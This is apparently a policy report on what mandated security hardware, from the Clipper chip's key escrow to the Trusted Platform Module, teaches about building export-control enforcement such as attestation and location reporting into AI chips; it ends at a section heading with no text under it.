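# Lessons from mandated security hardware for enforcing controls on AI chips

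## How a chip can enforce a rule, and what is asked of AI chips

Mandated security hardware is circuitry that a government, a licensor or a dominant company requires in devices that other people will own, to help enforce a rule. Familiar examples are copy protection in DVD players and the notorious Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in the 1990s and that gave its agencies a way to listen in. The idea has since been revived for AI chips, the processors (mostly Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs) on which companies train and run AI models. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department asked for proposals for hardware features that would limit the training of large AI models, and suggested that chips with such features could be exempt from some export restrictions. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the think tank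 Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes that request and argues for more research on the idea.

The rule at issue is an export control. Since 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. Even after the first sale, an item of US origin stays subject to the export regulations wherever it is, according to BIS's *Reexports and exports from abroad*. A person abroad who wants to pass it on may need a US licence, according to the bureau's 2015 guidance on re-exports. In practice, BIS can easily reach only the exporter. Exporters check each buyer against the Entity List, the bureau's blacklist of organisations. CNAS notes that a new shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up, while investigators may need years to get one onto the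 list. After the sale, neither the exporter nor BIS has a reliable way to know who holds the chip.

AI chips also change hands often. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, interviewed in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), pointed out that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Each step is an opportunity for diversion, which means moving an exported chip to a user or country outside its authorisation. Tavenner cites one estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Estimates of this kind need some caution because they build on the ten or so schemes that prosecutors and journalists have exposed, and the true total is twice the known one if 50% of the trade is hidden, but ten times if 90% is.

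There is now little dispute that the trade exists. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to map routes by which restricted chips probably reach Chinese users, including university purchases. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing his company's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He also told the senators in writing that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

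This is why people want the chip itself to help enforce the rules. Feldgoise says that enforcement cannot stop all smuggling, and that the goal is to detect and disrupt the large rings. A control on the chip could help by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive, even if some chips still got through.

### Keys, roots of trust and attestation

Nearly all hardware security starts from a secret number stored inside a chip. This number is usually a private key, mathematically paired with a public key that anyone may know. The chip signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature came from that private key and that nobody has altered the message since. Every Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU released in 2022, has its own private key "burned into the fuses" at production, according to *Nvidia Hopper H100*, a page by the security software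 vendor Edgeless Systems. Nvidia also issues a signed certificate for the matching public key, which in effect confirms that the key belongs to a real H100.

The key identifies the chip, but a genuine chip can run altered software, so a second mechanism measures the software at startup. A small piece of code, fixed at manufacture, runs first. Before handing over to the next piece of software, it measures that piece by computing a short digital fingerprint that changes if the software changes at all. The next piece measures the one after it, and so on. Nothing measures the first piece, so somebody, normally the manufacturer, has to vouch for it. This bottom layer, usually a key and some fixed code, is the root of trust. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines it similarly, as the component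 that others must vouch for because no evidence about it exists.

Together, the key and the measurements let a remote party check the device. Suppose a company's server holds a valuable file that it may release only to a genuine H100 with approved firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip), and a machine somewhere on the internet requests the file.

1. The server sends the machine a random number that it has never used before.
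2. The GPU bundles that number with its startup measurements and signs the bundle with its private key.
3. The machine returns the signed bundle, together with Nvidia's certificate.
4. The server checks that the certificate really comes from Nvidia and that Nvidia has not withdrawn it. Then it uses the public key in the certificate to check the GPU's signature.
5. The server looks for its own random number in the bundle, which rules out a recording of some earlier reply, and compares the measurements with the known values for approved firmware.
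6. If everything matches, the server releases the file.

This is called attestation. A device signs a statement about its identity or the software it runs, and a distant party can check it. Here one server did all the checking, but two parties can share the job. Birkholz and colleagues compare this to a passport. The issuing agency checks a citizen's documents once, and an immigration desk later relies on the passport without rechecking the documents. For AI chips, the chip's maker could check the signed statement, and a regulator could rely on the maker's result.

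The reply shows that a chip with a key Nvidia vouched for was running known firmware a moment ago. It doesn't show who owns the chip, where it is or what it is computing, and each of those needs an additional check. To check location, the server can time the reply, since a signal takes longer to cover a longer distance. To measure the amount of computing, the chip needs a meter whose readings it can sign.

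All the information the server obtained also depends on trusting Nvidia. A control's key holder is whoever controls the secret keys it depends on. If a key holder lost or misused the key that signs certificates, the checks in steps 4 and 5 would provide little assurance.

### Enclaves, updates and revocation

In the example, the file is now on somebody else's machine. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's owner. The server can encrypt the file so that only the enclave can open it. Birkholz and colleagues list this among the ordinary uses of attestation, and give the example of a manufacturer that wants to keep customers from reading the AI model inside the devices they bought. Enclaves also matter for export rules, because a meter or a location check has to run where the owner cannot secretly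 change it.

Makers find faults in these protections after they have sold the hardware. They can repair some of them with new firmware, which the chip accepts only if the maker has signed it. A repair does little good if the owner can reinstall the faulty version, so makers also need revocation, which means withdrawing trust from a key, a device or a firmware version. By Nvidia's account, its V100 chips already authenticated their firmware, the next two designs added firmware revocation, and the H100 added a root of trust on the chip itself. Nvidia's *API Documentation* describes an online service that gives the current status of a device's identity certificate.

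However, a chip still works after its certificate is revoked. The server in the example would refuse to send it the file, but anyone who does not check the certificate could still run computations on the chip. Some faults are also in the fixed circuitry, which updates cannot change.

CNAS observes that leading AI chips already have many of the features needed for export enforcement, and cites iPhones, Google's data centres and anti-cheating systems in video games as proof that such controls work commercially. An important difference is whether the owner wants the control. Google checks its own chips because it wants to know if someone has compromised them, and Nvidia markets attestation to customers as confirmation that their systems are authentic and unmodified. A smuggler wants to defeat the control, and has physical access to the chip and unlimited time to work on it. CNAS concedes that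 commercial mechanisms are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls for mechanisms that can withstand attackers "potentially up to and including state-level actors".

### Controls that report, restrict or give access

A reporting control produces information and leaves the device running as before. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component in PCs that stores keys and records what software started, is mainly a reporting control. So is the attestation in Intel SGX, a technology that put enclaves into ordinary processors. For AI chips, policymakers want reports on identity, location and sometimes the size of a computation. Nvidia already has a tool for the first two, called Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced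 that it would require the tool for "neocloud" providers (newer companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States.

A restricting control makes the device refuse a job or do it more slowly. Digital rights management (DRM), the technology that limits how a buyer can play or copy media, works by refusal. Nvidia's mining limiter of 2021 slowed certain graphics cards when their owners used them to mine cryptocurrency. The proposals for AI chips include operating licences that run out after a set amount of computation, and limits on how many chips can work together. Limits on numbers could restrict the training of leading models because it takes a very large number of chips that exchange data at high speed. O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions. In one, the maker assembles a fixed group of chips that communicate quickly with each other and only slowly with anything outside.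 In the other, each chip checks the identity of its neighbours and limits their number to a cap that a regulator or other trusted body can raise or lower. Neither version would affect smaller jobs. One drawback of the fixed group is that chips in large clusters fail regularly and operators need to swap them.

The third kind gives an outside party access to what the owner is doing. The clearest example is the Clipper chip, which relied on key escrow, in which a third party stores a copy of a decryption key so that an authorised agency can obtain it. The main AI-chip proposals do not include such access, and CNAS argues that well-designed mechanisms need neither secret monitoring nor back doors.

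These boundaries are less firm in practice. A location report becomes a restriction once somebody acts on it, and O'Gara and colleagues mention chips that would stop working in prohibited places. A detailed report on a customer's computing could also expose trade secrets, even without an escrowed key. So a buyer has reason to consider not only what a mechanism does when the chip is sold, but also what its key holder could make it do later.

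### Who can require a control

A mandate, a requirement to include a control in hardware, can come from four sources. A law can impose it. A government can make it a condition of its own purchases and hope that the rest of the market follows. The owner of a technology can include it in the licence that manufacturers need to use that technology (a private contract, unrelated to an export licence). Or the owner of a dominant platform can impose it, as Microsoft did when it required a TPM for Windows 11.

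Few of the historical cases were required by law. The clearest exceptions are digital audio recorders and video cassette recorders, which US statutes of the 1990s required to have copy controls. Two cases began without any mandate, as a manufacturer's decision about its own product.

| Case | Main kind of control | Where the requirement came from |
|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip | Third-party access | Government purchasing; voluntary for private buyers |
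| Trusted Platform Module | Reporting | Dominant platform (Windows 11) |
| Digital audio and video cassette recorders | Restricting | Law |
| DVD, Blu-ray and the HDCP video link | Restricting | Technology licence |
| Game consoles | Restricting | The platform's owner |
| Intel SGX | Reporting, with an enclave | Intel's own decision |
| Nvidia mining limiter | Restricting | Nvidia's own decision |

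AI chips could be subject to several of these at once. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would be a legal mandate, while Nvidia's rule for neoclouds is a mandate by a dominant supplier. CNAS prefers an incentive that would exempt chips with approved features from new export restrictions.

### Four questions for each case

The first measure for comparing such different cases is adoption, meaning who took up the hardware and why. The number of units shipped matters, but so does the share of devices with the control switched on, because a component may ship in millions of machines and sit unused in most of them. The installed base also matters, because a new hardware requirement does not change devices already in use. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers over 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The smuggling estimate for 2024 and 2025 alone is more than four times that figure.

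Circumvention means any way of using a device without obeying the control built into it. This report measures it by the number of years between the first sale and the first public failure, the published cost of that failure, and whether the maker could repair devices it had already sold. The number of years overstates the strength of some controls, because a weak control may last for decades if nobody much wants what it guards, and failures that stay secret are not counted.

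Trust in the key holder is harder to quantify, but the record can still show who held the keys, whether outsiders could inspect the arrangement, and whether the holder ever lost or misused a key.

Market resistance shows up in sales lost to products without the control, in buyers who leave it switched off, and in the time from a product's announcement to its withdrawal. Makers also resist, by lobbying or delaying. For AI chips, the market could conceivably favor a control instead, since Nvidia might be allowed to sell chips in more countries if they reliably report their location. O'Gara and colleagues make this argument, but add that governments might need extremely high confidence in the mechanism before rolling back any export controls, and would probably still want other safeguards.

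## The Clipper chip: encryption with a government key, 1993 to 1996

The Clipper chip encrypted telephone calls, and the US government kept a copy of every chip's key. The Clinton administration announced it in April 1993, and it had failed commercially by 1996. In 2025 Nvidia cited Clipper as a warning against building controls into AI chips, but others disputed the comparison. The chip had several weaknesses, and the most famous one probably did not cause its failure.

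### A telephone without a back door

In 1992 AT&T announced the TSD-3600, a box that sat between the base of an ordinary telephone and its handset. It turned speech into digital data and encrypted it with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), then the official US cipher. If both callers had one, nobody could practically listen in, even with a warrant. The cryptographer Matt Blaze, who worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the government worried that criminals would use the devices to defeat wiretaps.

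Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control* quotes a classified 1992 report in which the FBI warned of "an electronic sanctuary for conducting criminal activities". The bureau argued for banning any encryption that law enforcement could not decrypt in real time.

The government got AT&T to change the product instead of seeking a ban. At the Justice Department's request, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, designed a replacement chip with stronger encryption and a way for police to decrypt calls. AT&T agreed to use the chip, and the government agreed to buy some of the devices. In a February 1993 briefing for the White House, the FBI's director, William Sessions (1993), put the planned purchase at 9,000 devices for about $1,000 each, or $9 million. Each device would cost roughly half as much as the secure telephones that federal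 agencies were then buying. The money would most likely come from a Justice Department fund of assets seized from criminals.

AT&T recalled the DES version, and it soon disappeared from shops. The government had removed an unescrowed rival from the market with one purchase order, without a law or court ruling.

### Voluntary for buyers, with pressure on makers

The private sector was never required to use Clipper. In *Public Encryption Management* (White House, 1993), President Clinton instructed the Attorney General to "request" that makers of encrypting equipment install the chip. He also told the Commerce Department to write a purchasing standard for federal agencies within six months.

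The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took ten months to produce the standard, which it published in February 1994 as Federal Information Processing Standard 185 (FIPS 185). The standard was voluntary, even for federal agencies. According to NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), agencies could specify escrowed encryption in their contracts without first obtaining a waiver from the DES standard. One federal organisation declined to support the plan because it might have to replace or modify equipment it already owned. NIST expected agencies to adopt the chip slowly, as their old devices wore out.

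The pressure on everyone else came through purchasing and export licences. *It Came From Planet Clipper*, by the law professor Michael Froomkin (1996), explains that the government needed these indirect means because Congress had never given the executive branch any power over private encryption, or any authority to set up an escrow system. The government instead tried to "rig the market", as Froomkin puts it. Clipper's backers hoped that large federal orders would lead people to adopt it without a law. Anyone who wanted to hold encrypted conversations with the government would buy a compatible device, the growing number of users would attract others, and bulk orders would push the price below that of unescrowed products.

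Export licensing gave the government more influence. US law classed encryption as a munition, so a manufacturer needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad, and the government generally refused licences for software with keys longer than 40 bits. (Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try.) Americans could legally use encryption of any strength within the country. But most software companies sold one version of each product worldwide, so the export limit in effect also set the strength of encryption sold in the US, and Windows 95 came with no encryption at all.

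Clipper offered 80-bit keys and the prospect of export. In 1993 the White House said it expected to grant export licences case by case to US companies that wanted to protect their own communications overseas, and that it would review wider sales. A manufacturer considering the chip that year had to commit to the design before knowing how many foreign customers it could serve. Blaze remembers a broader offer of strong encryption that companies could freely sell abroad.

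Many people also doubted that the scheme would stay voluntary. When asked what would happen if Clipper failed, the White House called legal restrictions on other encryption "a fundamental policy question" for a later review. Five industry organisations and 200 individuals asked NIST for guarantees that the standard was not a first step towards banning other encryption. NIST replied that the administration would not propose new legislation to limit encryption. The worry was reasonable, given what the FBI had asked for in 1992.

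### How authorised access was meant to work

Clipper encrypted calls with Skipjack, a cipher that the NSA had designed and kept secret. Skipjack's 80-bit keys gave about 17 million times as many possibilities as the 56-bit keys of DES.

1. At the start of a call, the dealer's telephone and the one at the other end agreed on a new key for that call only, the session key.
2. Each chip then sent the other a block of data, the Law Enforcement Access Field. This contained the session key, encrypted with a permanent "unit key" unique to that chip, together with the chip's serial number and a check value. An outer layer of encryption, using a "family key" common to all Clipper chips, covered the whole field.
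3. A chip would refuse to decrypt the call until it had received a field that passed its check.
4. With legal authority for a wiretap, normally a court order, the FBI recorded the encrypted call and the access field.
5. The agents used the family key to remove the outer layer and read the serial number.
6. They took the serial number and proof of their authority to two escrow agencies. Each held one half of the unit key and handed it over.
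7. The agents combined the halves, recovered the session key and decrypted the call.

The two "halves" were not simply the first and last 40 digits of the key. Each was a full 80-bit number, A or B, and the unit key U was their bit-by-bit combination:

U = A ⊕ B

The operation ⊕ gives 0 where two bits match and 1 where they differ. If A is random, someone who holds only B learns nothing about U, because every possible U remains equally likely. A corrupt employee at one agency therefore could not decrypt anything alone.

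Once the agents had the unit key, however, they could decrypt any call on that telephone, including later ones, and hear both sides. One industry organisation objected that this ability would outlast the court order and extend to past calls that someone had recorded. NIST answered that procedures would control the use of the key, and that future chips could include technical limits.

Keeping the Skipjack cipher secret was part of the enforcement, because if it had been public, anyone could have built a compatible device without the access field. The chip therefore had to resist laboratories trying to take it apart and read its contents. NIST gave estimates that one of the then-current chips would be protected for one to four years against specialised laboratories investing $1 million to $4 million. That might have been adequate for a telephone accessory, but it was not much for a design in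 which every unit held the same secrets, since one successful laboratory could have exposed the cipher and the family key for the entire product line.

### The two escrow agencies

The FBI had recommended two "disinterested" custodians from outside law enforcement. The Attorney General picked NIST and the Automated Systems Division of the Treasury Department. Both belonged to the executive branch, as did the police and intelligence agencies that would request keys.

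According to Froomkin's legal analysis, the safeguards were fairly elaborate but had no basis in statute. The agencies had issued them as internal procedural rules, which the government could change at any time, perhaps without telling the public. The Attorney General's procedures expressly created no rights for people whose calls the government intercepted. A victim of an illegal wiretap could sue the wiretapper, but apparently had no remedy against an escrow agency, even if the agency had been negligent and ignored its own rules. The owner of a Clipper telephone also could not get a copy of her own key.

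Outsiders could do little to check the arrangement. The White House offered to let a panel of independent cryptographers study Skipjack, and NIST later reported that independent experts had examined it and that it contained no trap doors. Everyone else had to trust those experts. Leading experts complained in a letter to Clinton, published by the advocacy group Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR 1994), that surveillance agencies had developed the plan in secret and that critical parts were still classified. Splitting the key also depended more on procedure than on engineering. When a commenter pointed out that the chip itself did not enforce control by two parties, NIST acknowledged that this had not been among the original design criteria.

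There is no known theft or misuse of an escrowed Clipper key. But few of the telephones were in use, so this is weak evidence that the database would have stayed secure with millions of keys.

### Who bought it

AT&T was the only company to build a full product around the chip. Its Clipper model, the TSD-3600E, sold for over $1,000. The chip itself cost only $26 once programmed, according to Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip*.

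The best account of sales is Blaze's text accompanying his photograph *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*. He writes that the government was the product's only major customer, and that most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for more than ten years. Blaze was a critic of the plan and gives no exact count, but the rest of the record fits his account. AT&T also sold versions with other ciphers, and later made one that could switch between Clipper and the others depending on the telephone at the other end. AT&T eventually sold the division.

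In February 1994, CPSR (1994) had expected higher sales, estimating that the government had about 10,000 chips on order and that total purchases that year would reach 70,000. NIST also budgeted for more than a pilot, with $14 million to set up the escrow system and $16 million a year to run it. With 9,000 telephones, the running cost would have been almost $1,800 per telephone per year, more than the price of the device. Even with 70,000, it would have been around $230.

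Capstone, a related chip with the same cipher and a similar escrow scheme, did better than Clipper. It went into a card for encrypting email and files, which the Defense Department adopted as the standard for its messaging system, with a projected two million users. Froomkin, who reports that projection, judged that the card had some success but was far from dominating the market. The military had much less reason than a private buyer to object to the government holding its keys.

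Clipper was unpopular with the public from the start. NIST received 320 comments on the draft standard, 298 of them from industry and individuals, and nearly all of those were opposed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had collected and forwarded 225 of the comments, so the count exaggerates how many people had reached that view independently. A poll reported in Time (1994) is better evidence. Two-thirds of the 1,000 Americans surveyed considered the privacy of calls more important than preserving police wiretaps, and 80% opposed Clipper after hearing about it. Few of them can have known much about the chip beforehand, so the 80% may partly reflect how the interviewers described it. The following month, CPSR delivered a petition against Clipper with more than 47,000 signatures to the White House, according to its press release, *"Clipper" Petition Delivered to White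 House*.

The commenters had also objected that criminals were unlikely to choose a telephone that the government had announced it could tap. NIST answered that the administration wanted to make escrowed devices widespread and affordable. Widespread use would have partly met the objection, because criminals also use ordinary products, and many would have used Clipper telephones if shops had sold nothing else. But Clipper would have had to become the default, and a voluntary chip with one maker was never close to that.

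### The 1994 flaw

In 1994 the NSA gave Blaze a prototype of the Capstone card to test and agreed that he could publish his results. He found that the check meant to enforce escrow was too weak, so a user could use the strong encryption without the government being able to read what they encrypted. The *New York Times* put the story at the top of its front page that June, a little over a year after the White House announced the chip.

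The flaw threatened the government's access but did not expose users' calls. NIST stressed this at once in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, quoting Blaze's own draft to show that the encryption was as strong as before and that his methods were of limited use in live telephone calls. NIST added that the designers had known users could defeat the access feature and had accepted the risk. It said that anyone determined to avoid escrow would more likely buy a device without it. This is a sensible defence of the engineering, but in making it NIST also conceded that the chip would mostly bind people who were not trying to evade it.

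Stewart Baker, the NSA's top lawyer from 1992 to 1994, has complained that the press distorted Blaze's finding. In a passage quoted in cryptographer Matthew Green's *A history of backdoors* (2015), Baker points out that evading escrow took considerable effort and that Blaze never questioned the security of the chip's encryption. Baker thinks journalists mention vague "security flaws" because this fits the story that government access always makes everyone less safe.

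Green accepts the facts but rejects the conclusion. He argues that the secret cipher, the tamper-resistant hardware and the escrow database all existed to guarantee government access, so an elementary mistake in the part that enforced that access undermined the whole investment. He also cites a government restriction that did harm users. US export rules encouraged weak ciphers in the 1990s, and these survived in web software. In March 2015, more than a third of websites, including the NSA's, were vulnerable to attacks that exploited them.

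Baker is right that Clipper is poor evidence that escrow exposes users to eavesdroppers. The web ciphers are better evidence of harm, although they involved weakened encryption rather than escrowed keys. But Clipper failed the test of whether hardware can hold its owner to a rule, and Green's criticism is valid.

There is less evidence that the flaw caused Clipper's commercial failure. The government kept promoting key escrow for about three more years, and none of the people Jarvis and Martin interviewed named Blaze's paper as the deciding factor. Blaze thinks the paper may have hastened the end, but that key escrow would probably have failed even with a sounder mechanism.

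### From escrow to "key recovery"

As Clipper faltered, the administration proposed key escrow in software instead of hardware. Private companies would be allowed to hold the keys, and products with escrow could be exported with somewhat stronger encryption in return. Froomkin thought the conditions made such products almost impossible to sell. For example, an escrowed program would have had to refuse to communicate with unescrowed ones.

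In October 1996 Vice President Al Gore made a more generous offer, under the new name "key recovery". For two years, companies could export products with 56-bit keys if they committed to building key recovery into future products. The licences ran for six months at a time, and a company that made no progress could lose its licence. Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM and the encryption firm RSA, formed an alliance to work on the idea, and the alliance grew to more than fifty companies.

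It is unclear how many of the alliance's members were sincere. Jim Bidzos, the head of RSA, told Jarvis and Martin that some wanted to help, while others just didn't want to refuse the government outright. In September 1997, while RSA was still in the alliance, he wrote in the *New York Times* that key recovery was like giving the government the keys to people's personal and professional lives. An export concession was enough to get companies to sign up, but it gave them much less reason to finish the work because they received the benefit first.

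The government stopped pursuing the policy around the end of 1997, and later relaxed the export rules so that mass-market products could use strong encryption without a special licence. The NSA published Skipjack in June 1998. FIPS 185 remained a federal standard long after anyone had a use for it. NIST's *Proposed Withdrawal of Six Federal Information Processing Standards* (2015) recommended withdrawing it because Skipjack was no longer approved for government use. The withdrawal took effect on 19 October 2015. Only one organisation had commented on the proposal, and it was in favour, according to NIST's *Announcing the Withdrawal of Six (6) Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS)* (2015).

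### Why the plan failed

Jarvis and Martin have made the most systematic attempt at an explanation. Between October 2020 and March 2021 they approached 55 people, among them former officials, company heads, academics and activists. Just over 20% agreed to an interview. The article lists eleven interviewees, including Baker, Bidzos and Bruce McConnell, who had co-chaired the Clinton administration's working group on encryption. The researchers asked everyone the same questions and weighed the answers against reports, court records and press coverage.

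Most of the interviewees who discussed Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), the best-known free encryption program, thought it had mattered little to Clipper's failure, although free encryption software is a popular explanation and the one Crypto Museum favours. Philip Zimmermann had released PGP in the early 1990s, and it quickly spread around the world. But it was too difficult for ordinary people to use, and McConnell called it "background noise" in policy circles. Baker recalled that the NSA worried about products from large companies and expected small developers to make mistakes it could exploit.

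Blaze also makes a broader argument about software that does not depend on PGP. By the 1990s, computers could encrypt at almost no extra cost, but Clipper required special hardware, which made encryption expensive when it was rapidly becoming free. This seems a good explanation for why manufacturers avoided the chip, but it does not explain why software escrow also failed.

The court cases probably came too late to be the main reason the government gave up on escrow. In April 1996 a federal judge in California held that source code is a form of speech, which cast doubt on the export rules. But a judge in Washington had dismissed a similar challenge the month before, and the issue was still unsettled when the government dropped escrow. McConnell said that the policy papers sent to the President never mentioned the cases as material. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, disagreed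 and called the rulings the "main driver", though he tied them to a wider public revolt over privacy.

Congress was deadlocked and passed neither the bills to promote escrow nor the bills to free encryption from controls. An earlier study, by Pednekar-Magal and Shields in 2003, concluded that the White House dropped Clipper because Congress would otherwise have killed it, but the interviewees gave this conclusion little support.

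Microsoft and its allies argued that foreign customers would never buy American products if the US government could read their messages, and that these customers had alternatives. A trade association counted 143 foreign encryption products in 1993, against 133 American ones. The administration hoped other countries would adopt escrow too, so that American companies would not be at a disadvantage. France was sympathetic, but in 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, declined to endorse the idea, and the European Commission rejected it. McConnell called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". William Reinsch, who had run export controls at the Commerce Department, also thought industry's resistance was important, though not the only cause. Jarvis and Martin conclude that fear for the global growth of US technology companies was most likely decisive.

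Baker thinks a compromise might have been possible, for instance with Turkish agencies holding the keys to products sold in Turkey, but that "nobody looked too closely" at the industry's claim. Officials had no credible evidence of their own against it because, as Baker put it, nobody relies on the NSA for market studies.

The study is limited by its reliance on eleven people's memories of events about 25 years earlier, and the four-fifths who did not take part might have remembered them differently. Jarvis and Martin acknowledge that secrecy laws may have restricted what former officials could say, and that interviewees may have been defending their own records. Bidzos, for example, gave much of the credit to a lobbying network he had helped to mobilise. McConnell and Reinsch also credited industry, and their accounts are more persuasive because they had worked for the administration that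 lost the dispute. George, the only interviewee who thought industry had not been a big influence, may not have been well placed to see industry's lobbying from inside the NSA.

Jarvis and Martin ask why the government abandoned key escrow in 1997, which is a different question from why Clipper itself had failed commercially at least a year earlier. Foreign buyers can hardly account for the unopened boxes, which the US government had bought for itself, or for the lack of interest among Americans. The chip more likely failed because of its price, cheaper alternatives and distrust of the escrow agencies. Senator Patrick Leahy had warned of that distrust at a hearing in May 1994, saying in testimony archived by Elon University that without ironclad safeguards, even law-abiding people would not want the device. Distrust also affected the export dispute, since a company in Germany or Japan had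 even less reason than an American one to leave its keys with the US Treasury.

The need for escrow was also less urgent than its backers had claimed. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who advised the FBI and was one of Clipper's most prominent defenders, told Jarvis and Martin that the bureau had not been having much trouble with encryption at the time. Blaze found that this was still true of investigators in 2010, more than a decade after escrow ended. According to that year's official wiretap statistics, they encountered encryption in six of 3,194 cases, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. They had found other ways to get it, often from computers where people kept their messages unencrypted. Baker maintains that unbreakable encryption is only now starting to cause serious harm.

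## The Trusted Platform Module: from early opposition to a Windows requirement

When an industry alliance introduced the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) around 2000, critics expected this security component to take control of the PC away from its owner. When Windows 11 began requiring a TPM in 2021, most complaints were instead about having to replace a working computer. Microsoft did more than any government to spread the TPM, and many of the chips sat unused for years after they were sold.

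### How a TPM works

A TPM can be a separate chip on the motherboard, or firmware that runs in a protected part of the processor. Its most common job is to guard an encrypted disk. On a laptop with BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, it works roughly like this:

1. The TPM generates a key of its own. The private half never leaves the TPM unencrypted.
2. As the laptop starts, each piece of software sends the TPM the next one's fingerprint before handing over.
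3. The TPM combines the fingerprints, in order, into a running value that it keeps in a register.
4. When the owner first turns on encryption, Windows gives the TPM the disk key. The TPM encrypts this key together with the register value of a normal start, which engineers call sealing.
5. At every later start, Windows asks for the disk key back. The TPM releases it only if the current register value matches the sealed one.
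6. For attestation, the TPM signs the register value together with the distant server's random number.

The rule for updating the register in step 3 is

R_new = H(R_old ‖ m)

where m is the latest fingerprint, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and H is the function that computes fingerprints. Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a chosen value, and only a restart returns it to its starting point. A malicious program therefore can't erase the evidence of itself, because the piece of software before it recorded its fingerprint before it ran.

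If a thief starts the laptop from a different operating system, the register holds a different value and the disk stays encrypted. The owner can cause the same mismatch by accident, for example by changing the firmware, and then has to enter a recovery key.

A TPM can't stop a program from running. *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (Safford, 2002), an IBM researcher's reply to critics, stresses that the chip only receives requests and returns answers. If someone starts an altered operating system, the TPM records the change and the PC keeps running. Something else has to block it, such as a program that needs a sealed key or a server that requires a satisfactory report. The TPM also doesn't evaluate software. *Trusted Computing* (Schoen, 2003), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, points out that a fingerprint distinguishes one program from another but doesn't show whether either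 is safe.

### Palladium and the dispute over trusted computing

In October 1999, Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft formed the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance to write a common standard for the chip. More than 70 companies joined in the first month. Intel had recently put a readable serial number into its Pentium III processor, and the public reacted badly. Anderson (2003) suggests in *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* that this reaction led Intel to "seek safety in numbers".

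By Safford's account, IBM had a simpler motive. Companies were already buying smart cards and card readers to protect their employees' keys, and a similar chip soldered into the PC would cost much less. IBM was selling desktops and ThinkPad laptops with such a chip by 2000, before it had a standard to follow. ThinkPads with a chip built to the alliance's standard went on sale in May 2002.

A month later, Microsoft revealed a much more ambitious plan, called Palladium. It combined a security chip, changes to the processor, protected memory, and secure connections to the keyboard and screen. A small second operating system would run beside Windows and protect selected programs, even from Windows. The project had grown out of attempts to protect DVD films on PCs, and early publicity described Word documents that people could read for only a week. Microsoft later called such descriptions exaggerated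 and said Palladium would be off by default.

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge University, responded that summer with *Trusted Computing Frequently Asked Questions* (Anderson, 2002), which supporters translated into a dozen languages. His main worry was economic. In the following year's version, he imagined a law firm with protected documents from a thousand clients that wants to switch from Microsoft Office to a rival product. The firm would need digital permission from each client, so it would stay with Microsoft, which could then raise its prices. He also expected courts and governments to order documents deleted remotely once the technology made this possible.

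Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, thought the plan would stop PCs from being general-purpose computers. In his 2002 essay *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, he called it "treacherous computing" and warned that companies could change the rules after people had come to depend on their programs.

Schoen made a narrower argument, which has aged well. He objected to attestation that an owner cannot influence, but not to protected memory or sealed keys. He also rejected some popular fears, noting that under the specifications a PC could still run any program or operating system. In 2003, a bank's website could demand Microsoft's browser, but customers with another browser could make it identify itself as Microsoft's. Reliable attestation would prevent this, so any company with enough market power could dictate what software its customers ran. Schoen wanted a design in which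 the owner's wishes always came first, so that an owner could make the PC report software it wasn't running. This would have protected competition but made the reports useless for enforcing anything against the owner. The alliance did not adopt his idea.

In his reply, Safford distinguished the chip from Palladium and from digital copy protection (DRM). He called DRM "stupid" and said he had no quarrel with people who opposed it. Anderson had described a chip that takes charge of the PC at startup and checks for approved hardware and pirated software. Safford showed that neither the specification nor any product included these functions. He said the designers had meant to protect users from outside attacks on their software. They had not tried to make the chip withstand physical attack by its owner, as serious copy protection would require.

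Safford was right about the chip, and Anderson's 2003 version describes it as a passive monitor. But the larger objection was about what companies could build on top of the chip once most PCs had one, and Safford's point did not answer that. Some people said they could just turn the chip off. Anderson replied that they might then lose access to their files, their bank and other people's documents. He expected the consequences of turning it off to become intolerable for many people by 2008.

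Palladium failed well before then. In 2004 Microsoft said it would redesign the system, because customers and software companies did not want to rewrite their programs to use it. By 2005 the company had decided to ship only one part of it, the disk encryption that became BitLocker, with Windows Vista. Public criticism probably contributed, but the documented reason is the extra work for software developers.

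### Millions of chips with little to do

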